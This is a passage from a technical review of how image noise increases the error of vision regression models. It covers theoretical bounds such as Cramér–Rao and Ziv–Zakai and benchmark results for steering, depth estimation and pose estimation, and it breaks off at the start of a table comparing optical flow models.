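where c is the clean RMSE and G is the root mean square of the noise gains. The curve starts flat, because the increase at low noise is about G²σ²/(2c), so halving σ cuts the increase to a quarter. Once σ is well above c/G, the clean error hardly matters and the RMSE grows in proportion to σ. At σ = c/G itself, the RMSE is 41% above its clean value. Of two models with the same noise gain, the more accurate one therefore leaves the flat part sooner.

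The linear part agrees with theory for classical image alignment. *A Study of Image Analysis with Tangent Distance* (2014) derives an alignment error with two parts, and the part due to noise grows in proportion to the noise level.

Two such curves can cross. Suppose model A has a clean RMSE of 1° and a noise gain of 40° per unit of σ, and model B has 2° and 10°. They have the same error where

1 + 1,600σ² = 4 + 100σ²

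This gives σ² = 0.002, so σ ≈ 0.045, or about 11 grey levels.

| σ | Grey levels | RMSE of model A | RMSE of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0° | 2.0° |
| 0.02 | 5 | 1.3° | 2.0° |
| 0.045 | 11 | 2.1° | 2.1° |
| 0.08 | 20 | 3.4° | 2.2° |
| 0.1 | 26 | 4.1° | 2.2° |
| 0.2 | 51 | 8.1° | 2.8° |

Model A is twice as accurate on clean images, but its error is more than 50% larger than B's at σ = 0.08, the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The crossing is close to the 4.7% noise of the Samsung phone sensor in mid-grey areas at ISO 1250, so an ordinary camera in dim light could reverse this ranking. In general, the curves cross at

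σ = √[(c_B² − c_A²) / (G_A² − G_B²)]

Two models' error curves can cross only if the model with the lower clean error has the higher noise gain. If one model is lower on both, the formula predicts that it has the lower error at every noise level.

### When the noise differs between pixels

With signal-dependent Gaussian noise, pixel i has its own variance vᵢ = a·xᵢ + b. The derivation is otherwise the same:

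expected squared error ≈ e² + Σ vᵢ(gᵢ² + e·Hᵢᵢ)

Each pixel's squared slope is now weighted by the noise variance at that pixel, so the error depends on where the model is sensitive. For the example camera at one sixteenth of full exposure (a = 0.0016, read noise of 3 electrons), the noise in the raw image is 3.6% of full scale in a bright area (x = 0.8) and 1.0% in a dark one (x = 0.05). The output of a model with a noise gain of 40° scatters by 1.4° if all of its sensitivity is in the bright area and by 0.4° if it is all in the dark area.

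Gamma correction removes most of this difference. Under the square-root approximation, the noise in the finished image is 2.0% in the bright area and 2.3% in the dark one. If a model with the same noise gain read finished photographs, its predictions would scatter by 0.8° and 0.9° respectively.

Error also depends on how noise is correlated between pixels. If two neighbouring pixels each have noise of variance σ² with a correlation of 0.5, a model that adds them has an output variance of 3σ², while a model that subtracts one from the other has an output variance of σ². With independent noise, both would have a variance of 2σ². Blotchy noise, which is positively correlated between neighbouring pixels, should therefore hurt a model that relies on average brightness more than one that relies on fine edges, if both have the same noise gain for white noise.

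Clipping breaks the assumption that noise averages to zero, and the average shift of 0.4σ in each black pixel can add up across an image. If an image has 1,000 black pixels and the model's slope is 0.1 at each, the combined shift in the output is 40σ, while the random scatter from these pixels is only about 1.8σ. The squared error then contains a term proportional to σ, so the curve may not start flat.

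### Where the approximation fails

The Taylor expansion describes the model near the clean image, but noisy images are fairly far from it. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, and noise of σ = 0.05 moves it by 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19 units of distance. Changing a single value from 0 to 1, its full range, moves the image by one unit.

**Activation changes.** Most vision networks contain units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is linear and its gradient stays the same. Noise switches many units, and the gradient at the clean image doesn't determine the slopes after they switch. For example, a unit whose clean input is slightly negative has a slope of zero, so the formula predicts no response to noise, but noise sometimes pushes the input above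 zero and raises the unit's average output. The true error curve can therefore bend above or below the predicted one, and the noise level where this begins has to be measured.

**Wrong matches.** Optical flow and stereo depth models look for the same patch of surface in two images. If noise makes a different patch look more similar, the error jumps by the distance between the two patches. With a probability p of a wrong match and a typical jump D, the mean squared error is roughly

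(1 − p)(c² + G²σ²) + p·D²

A model with an error of 0.3 pixels on correct matches has an RMSE of 2 pixels if 1% of its matches are wrong by 20 pixels. The gradient cannot be used to predict this increase, because it describes only small movements around the correct match.

Under the formula, error can grow without limit, but many models' outputs level off. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on inputs increasingly unlike their training data. On eight datasets, the predictions tended towards a constant, which was usually close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. For a model trained on squared error, that best answer is the mean of the training labels.

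Kang and colleagues traced this to the networks' later layers, which respond strongly to only a few patterns of activity. Unfamiliar images produce activity that fits these patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Only two of the eight datasets had continuous labels, and the tests with added noise used CIFAR-10, a classification dataset of small photographs. The tendency did not hold for adversarial inputs, and Kang and colleagues cannot yet predict when it will.

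### Two ceilings

If a model falls back on predicting the average answer, its RMSE approaches the standard deviation S of the true answers, and its R² approaches zero. For the small drone that turns towards open space, this upper limit on RMSE would be about 35°.

A model that makes confident but wrong predictions can do much worse. If its outputs have the correct mean and a standard deviation T but are unrelated to the true values, its RMSE is √(S² + T²). With T = S, this is 41% above the ceiling, or about 49° for the drone. If the outputs stick at one end of the 120° range, the RMSE is about 69°, assuming the true headings centre on the middle. Unless the designer restricts the output to a fixed range, T has no limit and neither does the error.

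At extreme noise levels, two models that both fall back on predicting the average have the same error, even if one has four times the noise gain of the other. Testing at those levels mostly compares how the models fail and gives little information about their error in moderate noise.

### The best achievable curve

Some error under noise is unavoidable because noise destroys information. The Cramér–Rao bound gives a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator, meaning one whose estimates average to the true value, whatever that value is.

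Let θ be the true answer, such as an object's horizontal position, and let x(θ) be the clean image. If θ changes by one unit, the pixels change at rates dx/dθ. Let k be the length of this list of rates. For white Gaussian noise, and with everything else in the scene known, the bound is

standard deviation of the estimate ≥ σ / k

Suppose an object has 1,000 pixels along its edges, and each changes by 0.2 for every pixel the object moves sideways. Then k = √(1,000 × 0.04) ≈ 6.3, and at σ = 0.05 the best precision any vision model can reach is 0.008 pixels. For a faint object with ten edge pixels that change by 0.05 each, the limit is 0.32 pixels, which is 40 times worse.

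The bound also sets a minimum noise gain. An unbiased model must raise its output by one unit when θ rises by one unit, so g·(dx/dθ) = 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |g| ≥ 1/k. A model can have a lower noise gain only if it responds too weakly to real changes in the scene.

*Fundamental Limits in Multi-image Alignment* (Aguerrebere, Delbracio and colleagues, 2016) derives a lower bound on the squared error of estimating the shift between noisy images of the same scene. The bound is proportional to the noise variance σ² and inversely proportional to the energy of the image's brightness gradients, so sharp, high-contrast scenes are easier to align. If the clean scene is unknown, the bound is twice as high as for alignment to a clean reference, because both images contain noise.

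The Cramér–Rao bound is too optimistic at high noise, because it considers only small errors around the true value. Estimators based on matching reach a point where their error suddenly rises far above it, which engineers call the threshold effect. Mallat, Gezici and colleagues (2014), in *Statistics of the MLE and Approximate Upper and Lower Bounds*, distinguish three regions:

- In the **asymptotic region**, at low noise, a good estimator reaches the Cramér–Rao bound.
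- In the **threshold region**, the estimator sometimes picks a wrong match, and its error climbs steeply.
- In the **a priori region**, at high noise, the data are useless and the estimate can fall anywhere in the range of possible answers.

They illustrate the effect with the arrival time of a radio pulse. The receiver slides a copy of the pulse along the noisy signal and picks the best match. Because this pulse oscillates four billion times a second, there are false matches 250 picoseconds apart. The table covers 1,000 simulated pulses at each signal-to-noise ratio:

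| Signal-to-noise ratio | Cramér–Rao bound (ps) | Actual RMSE (ps) | Estimates near the correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 4 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 15 dB | 7 | 31 | 985 |
| 10 dB | 12 | 196 | 773 |

From 20 to 10 dB, the noise level about triples and the error grows 49-fold. At 15 dB, 15 wrong matches cause nearly all of the error. The wrong-match formula, with p = 0.015 and D = 250, also gives 31 picoseconds. A pulse with twice the frequency had half the error bound at 20 dB but 3.5 times the actual error, because its false matches were closer together and easier to confuse with the correct one. Fine repeated detail in images, such as a fence or a tiled wall, could have the same effect on a motion or stereo model because it allows great precision but also creates many false matches.

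### The Ziv–Zakai bound

The Ziv–Zakai bound remains useful at high noise. *A Comprehensive Study on Ziv-Zakai Lower Bounds on the MMSE* (2024) distinguishes it from the Cramér–Rao family because it turns estimation into a choice between hypotheses. The bound relies on the fact that nobody can estimate θ precisely if they can't tell it from θ + h.

Let θ be equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width T. Let P(h) be the lowest possible probability of error when choosing between two values that are h apart, and suppose that it depends only on h. Then

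mean squared error ≥ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ h(T − h)·P(h) dh

For two known images in white Gaussian noise, P(h) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds |x(θ + h) − x(θ)| / (2σ). At low noise, only images separated by a very small h are hard to tell apart, and the integral is about σ²/k², the Cramér–Rao bound on the variance. At high noise, P approaches ½ and the integral approaches T²/12. This is the variance of the true answers, so the bound levels off at the mean squared error of a model that always outputs their average.

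*Ziv-Zakai Bound for Near-Field Localization and Sensing* (Decarli and Dardari, 2026) confirmed both limits for a radio transmitter at an unknown distance of up to 5 m from an antenna array. At high noise, the Ziv-Zakai bound levelled off at a mean squared error of about 2 m², or an RMSE of 1.4 m. It also predicted the noise level at which a real estimator's error departs from the Cramér–Rao bound.

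Aguerrebere and colleagues tested the theory on four natural images of 256 × 256 pixels. They shifted the images by up to five pixels in each direction, added white Gaussian noise and ran a standard alignment method 100 times per setting. At very low noise, the method's error reached the Cramér–Rao bound, and aligning more than two images brought no benefit. At higher noise, the error rose sharply and then levelled off, as the Ziv–Zakai bound predicts. With more images, the sharp rise occurred at a noise level several decibels higher.

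### Forced and avoidable error

Let m be the best possible estimate from a noisy image, which is the average of θ over all scenes that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. The mean squared error of any model f then splits exactly into two parts:

mean of (f − θ)² = mean of (m − θ)² + mean of (f − m)²

Lost information forces the first part on every model. A better model could avoid the second.

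For most vision tasks, nobody can calculate m, because that would require the probability of every possible image at every depth or steering angle. But any model's error gives an upper bound on m. At σ = 0.1, model A has a mean squared error of 17 square degrees and model B has 5, so at least 12 of A's 17 square degrees are avoidable. We don't know how much of B's error is avoidable.

In *Model-free estimation of the Cramér-Rao bound*, Starshynov, Weimar and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate the bound from measurements alone. They hid a small reflecting square behind a thin layer of glycerol containing drifting particles, lit it with a laser and trained neural networks to locate the square from a single camera frame. The particles scattered the light into a new random pattern for each frame, so most of the randomness came from the scattering rather than the camera. The bound still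 applies, because it covers any kind of randomness.

Starshynov and colleagues tested six levels of scattering, measured by optical thickness, the length of the light's path divided by the average distance it travels between scattering events. Optical thickness ranged from 0 (no scattering sample) to 5. For each level, they used 125,000 training images and 5,000 test images at each of 25 target positions. To estimate the bound, they converted the pixel values into nearly independent components and measured how much the distribution of each changed when they shifted the images slightly. A larger change means the images contain more information about position.

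They compared four network designs at an optical thickness of 4.2, where the bound was 5.0 µm. A plain convolutional network came close to the bound but had a large bias that varied with the target's position. Adding pixel coordinates as extra inputs greatly reduced the bias without loss of precision. They trained this version 25 times at each thickness and corrected the remaining bias. Its average spread was very close to the bound at low thickness, and rose from about 2.5 µm without scattering to 12.8 µm at a thickness of 5.

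Tests with targets of different sizes, at a thickness of 2.5, show a wider gap:

| Width of the target (display pixels) | Cramér–Rao bound (µm) | Spread of the network's estimates (µm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 20.7 | 3.8 |

The bound less than doubled from the middle-sized target to the smallest, but the network's spread nearly quadrupled. For the smallest target, the bound accounts for only about 7% of the network's variance. Starshynov and colleagues estimate that the bound's uncertainty is typically 30%, and 40% for the strongest scattering, which is too little to explain these gaps. They suggest that a larger network might do better in strong scattering. Their results support the view that a network can come near the limit in easy conditions and still have much avoidable error in hard ones.

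### Why a biased network can fall below the bound

The usual Cramér–Rao bound applies only to unbiased estimators. A model that always outputs "10 m" has zero variance, which is below any bound, but it is wrong at every other distance. Three of the four designs that Starshynov and colleagues tested fell below the bound early in training because they initially placed every target at the centre.

A small bias can also reduce the total error. Suppose an unbiased estimator reaches the bound with variance C, and the true answers have variance S² around a mean of zero. Multiplying every estimate by a factor r between 0 and 1 reduces the variance to r²C but adds a mean squared bias of (1 − r)²S². The best factor is r = S²/(S² + C), which gives a mean squared error of

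C·S² / (C + S²)

This is always less than C. If the bound and the spread of the answers are both 10°, halving every estimate gives an RMSE of 7.1°. At low noise, r is close to 1 and the benefit nearly disappears. At high noise, r approaches zero and the estimator's output approaches the average answer.

In a radar study, *Data-Driven Target Localization*, Venkatasubramanian, Gogineni and colleagues (2024) trained a regression network to estimate the direction and speed of simulated targets, with directions between 20° and 30° and speeds between 175 and 190 m/s. The network had a large bias and a mean squared error below the Cramér–Rao bound. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues stress that it did not beat the bound, which does not apply to biased estimators. The narrow ranges gave the network useful prior knowledge, but the same bias would harm its estimates for targets outside them.

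### What the theory of classifiers adds

Before 2020, much of the theory of noise in vision networks concerned classifiers. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and chooses the label by its sign. As in regression, noise changes the score by an amount with standard deviation σ|w|, but the label changes only if the score crosses zero. For an image at distance δ from the decision boundary, this happens with probability Φ(−δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

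Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relation in reverse, with the error rate giving the distance to the boundary. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies a distance of 0.23. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the noise has a length of about 5.5, so an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change more than 20 times smaller. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate and the distance for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for most images the two were related nearly as they would be in a linear model.

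*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ. For a linear classifier, the ratio of the noise it tolerates to the input's distance from the decision boundary is proportional to |w| / |√Σ·w|. For independent pixels, the squared denominator is Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ², which weights each pixel's squared slope wᵢ² by its noise variance vᵢ, as in the regression formula. For white noise, the ratio is about √d, where d is the number of input values.

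Franceschi and colleagues tested a signal-dependent case with the VGG-19 network on 30,000 ImageNet images. They added noise only to pixels above a brightness threshold, with variance proportional to brightness, and kept its total strength the same for every image. The theory predicted that the network would tolerate noise between ½√d and 2√d times as large as the smallest change that alters the label. This was roughly correct, but the network's tolerance often exceeded the upper limit on images with many white pixels. The researchers suggest that the prediction fails there because white pixels are often background, so their positions are not random with respect to the classifier's gradient. A network less sensitive to the background would tolerate more noise on these images.

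The gradient's role and the √d gap both carry over to regression. As long as the model is nearly linear, white noise of length σ√d typically shifts a regression output by σ|g|, while a worst-case change of the same length shifts it by √d times as much. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388. The finding that deep classifiers behave almost linearly in moderate noise indirectly supports the regression formula, but it covers only classifiers' scores near their decision boundaries.

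Error grows with noise differently in regression than in classification. In the example from Ford and colleagues, halving the noise to σ = 0.05 reduces the classifier's error rate from 1% to about two in a million, but in a regression model with the same gradient, it only halves the scatter of the output.

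## How does error grow in measured regression tasks?

In theory, a regression model's error curve starts flat, then rises in proportion to the noise and eventually levels off. Checking this requires measuring the error at several known noise levels σ. Most published tests of steering, depth and pose models report only an average over several noise levels, or whether a vehicle crashed. These results show how much damage noise does, but rarely the shape of the curve.

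### Steering angles on recorded drives

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used driving images from Audi, Honda and Waymo, and from SullyChen, a collection of about 10,000 frames made for learning to steer. Their main model was a convolutional network from Nvidia that had already steered a real car. They trained it on clean images, then tested it on images with white Gaussian noise at five levels.

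The metric was mean accuracy, the share of predictions with an error below a given tolerance, averaged over six tolerances (1.5°, 3°, 7.5°, 15°, 30° and 75°). A prediction that is off by 2° is within five of the six tolerances and scores 83%, while one that is off by 10° is within three and scores 50%.

| σ in grey levels | σ (0–1 scale) | Mean accuracy | Points lost per 10 grey levels since the previous row |
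|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 88.3% | – |
| 50 | 0.20 | 86.0% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 81.4% | 0.9 |
| 150 | 0.59 | 76.4% | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 73.2% | 0.6 |

These figures probably come from the SullyChen dataset. They are listed in an appendix without a dataset name, but the improvements shown there for a more robust model match those given for SullyChen elsewhere in the paper. Results for the other datasets are averaged over nine kinds of image change, so there is no separate curve for noise.

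The clean accuracy must be about 88%, because the model scored between 87.7% and 88.5% on images with barely visible colour changes. Noise of 20 grey levels therefore barely reduced accuracy. The decline is nearly linear from there to 150 grey levels, and it slows at the end.

Mean accuracy gives a very rough estimate of error. Each tolerance is 2 or 2.5 times the previous one, and an image's score drops 16.7 points for each additional tolerance it fails. The model's mean accuracy fell 15 points between the lowest and highest noise levels, which means the average image failed about one more tolerance, so error roughly doubled while σ rose tenfold.

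The weakest noise in this test is above the range of σ = 0.01 to 0.05 that is realistic for ordinary indoor or evening light. The flat start suggests that camera noise alone would hardly affect this network. But the measure doesn't capture small errors, since a prediction whose error grows from 0.5° to 1.4° still gets a perfect score.

Shen and colleagues also compared noise with blur, distortion and changes in colour and brightness. These have no common unit, so the team converted each into a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are by comparing the distributions of features that a classification network extracts from them. At equal FID, steering was least sensitive to blur and noise and most sensitive to brightness.

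FID depends on how strongly a classification network reacts to each kind of image change, which can bias comparisons between them. If the network reacts strongly to noise, noise with the same FID as a brightness change is comparatively mild. But the accuracies also suggest that brightness changes can do more harm than noise. When Shen and colleagues moved every pixel's brightness 20% of the way towards the maximum, mean accuracy dropped to 70.4%, lower than with noise of 200 grey levels.

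A likely reason is that a brightness change shifts all pixel values in the same direction, so their effects on the output can add up, while the effects of independent noise mostly cancel.

### Steering in closed loop

An offline test uses recorded images, so a bad prediction has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the model steers, so each prediction affects the images the camera captures next.

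When Clement and colleagues added noise to the input of their model car, one of the four working controllers kept driving. That controller feeds depth into the network's first layer as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, and uses an LSTM, a type of network that retains information from earlier frames. It still completed its laps without a crash when they raised the noise setting from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3.

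Offline error poorly predicted which controllers would work. The controller with the lowest mean squared error on recorded images, 0.0059, processed colour and depth in separate branches and crashed on the test track even without added noise. A controller with the same branches but a different memory network completed five laps, although its error was about 50% higher, at 0.0090.

This mismatch arises partly because offline error ignores the order of the mistakes. Suppose a controller receives 30 frames per second and makes independent random errors of 5°. Their average over one second is about 0.9° (5/√30). Another controller that always steers 2° too far left has a smaller offline error, but its mistakes do not cancel, so it pulls the car steadily to one side. Noise that only scatters the output may therefore do little harm to a moving car, while noise that shifts the average output can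 cause a crash.

Closed-loop driving can also amplify small errors. Clement and colleagues trained their networks on laps by an experienced driver, who rarely came close to the barriers. Once a controller drifts off the driver's usual line, it receives views that are rare in its training data, so its next predictions are likely to be worse.

Lap completion is a pass-or-fail result, so it gives no growth rate. Clement and colleagues also took a more gradual measure. They mapped the image regions that influenced the successful controller with and without noise, and compared the maps on a scale where 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.86, 0.75 and 0.67 at the three noise settings, so each step reduced it by less than the one before.

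The paper leaves unclear whether its noise levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are standard deviations or variances, and whether this counts as levelling off depends on which they are. If they are standard deviations, similarity falls more slowly as noise increases. If they are variances, σ is 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55, and similarity falls faster as noise increases, by about 0.04 per 0.1 of σ at first and about 0.08 later.

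### Depth from a single image

The usual noise test for depth models on driving scenes is KITTI-C, introduced by the RoboDepth benchmark in 2023. It adds synthetic corruptions to images from KITTI, a standard driving dataset. *OpenDepth* (Zhang, Li and Yang, 2026) tests six models on it, using published weights for the five built by others. The paper's own model, also called OpenDepth, adapts an image-editing network to output depth. DepthAnything-AC is a 2025 model designed for darkness, bad weather and other difficult conditions.

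The table gives the absolute relative error, in percent of the true distance:

| Model | Clean KITTI | KITTI-C, Gaussian noise | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaDepth | 8.5 | 27.4 | 18.9 |
| STEPS | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0.0 |
| DepthPro | 6.8 | 17.0 | 10.2 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 8.3 | 15.7 | 7.4 |
| DepthAnything-AC | 8.3 | 15.3 | 7.0 |
| OpenDepth | 6.3 | 14.1 | 7.8 |

Noise multiplied the error of five of the six models by between 1.8 and 3.2. STEPS, a model for night-time driving, was inaccurate even without noise, and its error stayed at 20.4% with noise. A ceiling on the error doesn't explain this, because DynaDepth's error rose well above 20.4%.

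Each model has only one error figure for clean images and one for noisy images. Two points are too few to show whether error grows linearly with noise, accelerates or has already levelled off.

The scoring method also leaves out some of the error that noise causes. Before computing the error, Zhang and colleagues fit a scale and an offset to each prediction, using the true depth of that image. If noise made a model place everything 20% too far away, the fit would remove the mistake completely. A car has no true depth map, so it can't make this correction, and noise could increase its error in metres by more than the amounts reported here.

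OpenDepth's error was highest under Gaussian noise, at 14.1%, compared with 12.6% in simulated darkness, 11.8% with motion blur and 11.7% with snow. Both Depth Anything models also had their highest error under noise. This contrasts with steering, but nobody has matched the strength of the corruptions between the two tests. If the difference is real, one possible reason is that a steering network can average over the whole image to produce a single number, while a depth network must estimate depth at every pixel and has less to average over for each one.

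### Body keypoints in people and animals

Keypoint estimation locates body joints, such as elbows and knees, in an image. *PoseBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 60 versions of 15 methods on ten kinds of corruption, each at five severities. It used two sets of human images, COCO and the more crowded OCHuman, and one set of animal images, AP10K, which covers 54 species.

They scored the models by mean average precision (mAP). This measure counts a person or animal as correct if the predicted joints are close enough to the true ones relative to body size, and averages the results over ten tolerances. A perfect model scores 100. On COCO with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, the models kept between 53% and 82% of their clean mAP. The following table compares four network designs on all three collections:

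| Model | COCO | OCHuman | AP10K (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBaseline, ResNet-50 | 71.8 → 46.9 (−35%) | 54.8 → 47.4 (−13%) | 68.1 → 41.2 (−39%) |
| SimpleBaseline, ResNet-101 | 72.8 → 48.9 (−33%) | 55.8 → 48.4 (−13%) | 68.3 → 43.5 (−36%) |
| ViTPose-B | 75.8 → 57.0 (−25%) | 61.0 → 54.4 (−11%) | 76.0 → 58.2 (−23%) |
| ViTPose-L | 78.2 → 63.0 (−19%) | 66.1 → 60.6 (−8%) | 79.6 → 65.0 (−18%) |

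The loss depends heavily on the test images. The share of mAP that each model lost was more than twice as large on COCO as on OCHuman, although Ma and colleagues used the same trained weights for both. They point out that the models had not trained on OCHuman, where people often partly block each other from view, so their clean scores there were lower. Images that a model already gets wrong cannot lower its score further.

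The form of the output mattered less. Some models output joint coordinates directly, which is regression in the strict sense. Others assign each coordinate to a bin or produce a heatmap that peaks at the joint. With the same ResNet-50 network, a heatmap model (SimpleBaseline) kept 65.3% of its clean mAP on COCO under Gaussian noise, a bin model (SimCC) 64.8% and a direct regression model (Poseur) 64.5%. PRTR, another direct regression model, kept only 59.6%, so the two regression models differed more from each other than Poseur did from the heatmap and bin models.

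It is unclear how strong this noise was, because Ma and colleagues list σ as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 without a unit. If σ is in grey levels, even the strongest noise would be barely visible and could hardly cut a model's score by a third, while on a 0–1 scale even the weakest would hide the image.

Their impulse noise gives better evidence of how strong the Gaussian noise was. It replaces 3% to 27% of the pixels, the same settings as in ImageNet-C, and it affected each model about as much as the Gaussian noise did (ViTPose-B's mAP was 57.1 with impulse noise and 57.0 with Gaussian noise). The Gaussian noise was therefore probably also at stress-test strength, far stronger than the noise from an ordinary camera.

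Ma and colleagues also plotted the results for ten models by severity, averaged over all corruptions. Every model got worse as severity increased. But the average combines noise with blur, compression and lighting changes, so the plot again doesn't show how error grows with noise alone.

### How errors in detection affect pose

In many pose systems, a detector first finds and crops each person or object, then a second network estimates the pose from the crop. If noise makes the detector miss a person or object, or crop the wrong area, the second network cannot correct the error.

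Ma and colleagues' results seem to favour two-stage models, which detect each person before locating their joints. Under Gaussian noise, a two-stage model built on HRNet-W32 kept 68% of its clean mAP, while three models that used the same network but found all the joints in an image before grouping them into people kept 53–55%. This comparison is fair only if the person detector also received noisy images, since clean ones would have made the two-stage model's task easier. The evaluation protocol does not specify which the detector received.

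In *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images*, Fischer, Zhang and Ilg (2025) separated the two effects. Their task is category-level pose estimation, in which the model has learned the type of object, such as a mug or a laptop, but not the particular one. They tested on images from REAL275, a dataset with 2,750 test images of six indoor scenes.

They tested three two-stage methods twice. In one test, the detector worked on clean images and only the crops contained corruptions. In the other, they corrupted the whole image before detection. They also tested their own model, which detects objects and estimates their poses in a single stage. A pose counts as correct here if it is within 10° of the true rotation and within half the object's size of the true position:

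| Method | Clean score | Loss with corrupted crops | Loss with corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLD-Net | 16.0% | 24% | 41% |
| DMSR | 45.2% | 10% | 22% |
| LaPose | 57.4% | 17% | 28% |
| Single-stage model | 66.1% | – | 13% |

The losses are relative to the clean score and averaged over eight kinds of corruption, so they do not isolate the effect of noise. The detector accounts for 40% to 53% of the total loss in the three two-stage methods. DMSR's pose network on its own had a smaller loss than the single-stage model, but this advantage disappeared once the detector also ran on corrupted images.

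Fischer and colleagues report eleven measures, with strict and loose tolerances for rotation, position and size. On each, DMSR's score with corrupted images was between 87% and 92% of its score with corrupted crops. This is roughly what we would expect if the detector lost about one object in ten, because a missing object fails every tolerance, while small shifts in the crop would mostly affect the strict ones.

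Missed objects can also distort ordinary error measures. A missed object has no predicted pose and therefore no error in degrees. If testers average only over the detected objects, the RMSE could even improve under noise, because the detector is likely to miss the faintest and most difficult objects first.

### Why the results do not yield one growth law

The table compares one model from each test. Only the curve for recorded drives has enough points to judge its shape.

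| Task and data | Model | Noise | Result without → with noise | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, recorded drives (probably SullyChen) | Nvidia network | White Gaussian, five levels from σ = 0.08 to 0.78 | Mean accuracy about 88% → 73.2% at the highest level | Flat at first, then nearly linear, slower at the end |
| Steering, model car | LSTM with colour and depth | Gaussian, 0.1 to 0.3 (σ or variance) | No crash → no crash | Unknown; pass or fail only |
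| Depth, KITTI-C | OpenDepth | Gaussian, one figure | Relative error 6.3% → 14.1% | Unknown; two points |
| Human keypoints, COCO | ViTPose-L | Gaussian, average of five levels | mAP 78.2 → 63.0 | Unknown; two points |
| Animal keypoints, AP10K | ViTPose-L | Gaussian, average of five levels | mAP 79.6 → 65.0 | Unknown; two points |
| Object pose, REAL275 | Single-stage model | Average of eight corruptions | Correct poses 66% → about 58% | Unknown; noise not separate |

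**Metrics.** Error growth for the same predictions can differ widely between metrics. Noise multiplied OpenDepth's relative error by 2.2. Zhang and colleagues also report the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Noise lowered that share from 96.2% to 81.3%, so the share outside this tolerance rose nearly fivefold, from 3.8% to 18.7%.

Plotting accuracy instead of RMSE also changes the shape of the curve. Model A from the theory has a clean RMSE of 1° and a noise gain of 40° per unit of σ. If its errors follow a normal distribution, 99.7% of its predictions are within 3° of the truth when there is no noise. That share is still 98% at σ = 0.02, but it drops to 53% at σ = 0.1 and 29% at σ = 0.2. From σ = 0.1 onwards, accuracy declines more slowly even though the RMSE keeps growing in proportion to the noise, so a levelling accuracy curve is not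 evidence that the error has levelled off.

Severity levels are often unevenly spaced. For Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, σ increases three times as much between the last two levels as between the first two. A plot of error against severity would therefore curve upwards even if error grew in exact proportion to σ.

If the software clips pixel values, the noise that reaches the model at high noise levels is smaller than the stated σ. Noise with σ = 100 then changes a mid-grey pixel by a root mean square of only 82 grey levels. Doubling σ to 200 raises this to 105, an increase of 27%.

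The slowdown in the steering curve disappears when noise is measured by the actual change in a mid-grey pixel. On that scale, the loss in accuracy per 10 grey levels rises over the whole range, from 0.8 points at the start to about 4 at the end. Neither scale is fully right, because clipping affects dark and bright pixels differently.

**Image resolution.** Most systems resize images before the network processes them, which can also change the noise. Clement and colleagues reduced their camera images from 848 × 480 to 212 × 120 pixels, so each new pixel covers 16 old ones. If the images contain white noise before resizing and the software takes a plain average of each block of 16 pixels, σ falls to a quarter of its original value. Noise added after resizing keeps its full strength.

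In a keypoint test, by contrast, noise is harder to average away for people who appear small in the image. A two-stage model enlarges their crops to a fixed size, which stretches each grain of noise into a blotch.

A larger input does not reliably improve accuracy on corrupted images either. Ma and colleagues compared inputs of 256 × 192 and 384 × 288 pixels. For SimpleBaseline with ResNet-50, the larger size raised clean mAP from 71.8 to 73.1 but lowered the average over all ten corruptions from 52.3 to 51.2. With the deeper ResNet-152, both scores rose, but the average under corruption rose by only 0.4 points.

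## Does the most accurate model on clean images stay the best under noise?

The most accurate model on clean images sometimes stays the best under noise, but clean accuracy doesn't reliably predict accuracy under noise. The ranking of models on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under noise in tests of optical flow and handwriting recognition, but it mostly stayed the same in tests of depth estimation, body keypoints and visual reasoning.

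### Nine optical flow models

RobustSpring, a benchmark by Oei and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison for a regression task. It uses the 2,000 test frames of Spring, a collection of computer-generated stereo videos. Each frame has 20 corrupted copies: four with noise, three with changed colours, five with blur, five with weather effects and three with lower image quality, such as heavy JPEG compression. Most of the other corruptions continue smoothly from one frame to the next, but the noise is drawn at random for each frame, so the two frames that a flow model compares have different noise patterns.

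Oei and colleagues set the strength of each corruption using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that equals 1 for identical images. They aimed for about 0.7 for most corruptions but 0.2 for noise, because noise lowers SSIM more than blur does. All four resulting types of noise are stronger than most camera noise. The Gaussian noise (σ = 0.115) and shot noise (23 photons in a white pixel) are close to level 2 of ImageNet-C, the speckle noise equals level 4, and the impulse noise, which replaces 7.5% of the values, is between levels 2 and 3.

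The table lists the nine flow models in order of clean error, lowest first. The last column gives a range derived from the other two, as explained below.

| Model | Clean end-point error (pixels) | Prediction shift under Gaussian noise (pixels) | Possible error under noise (pixels) |
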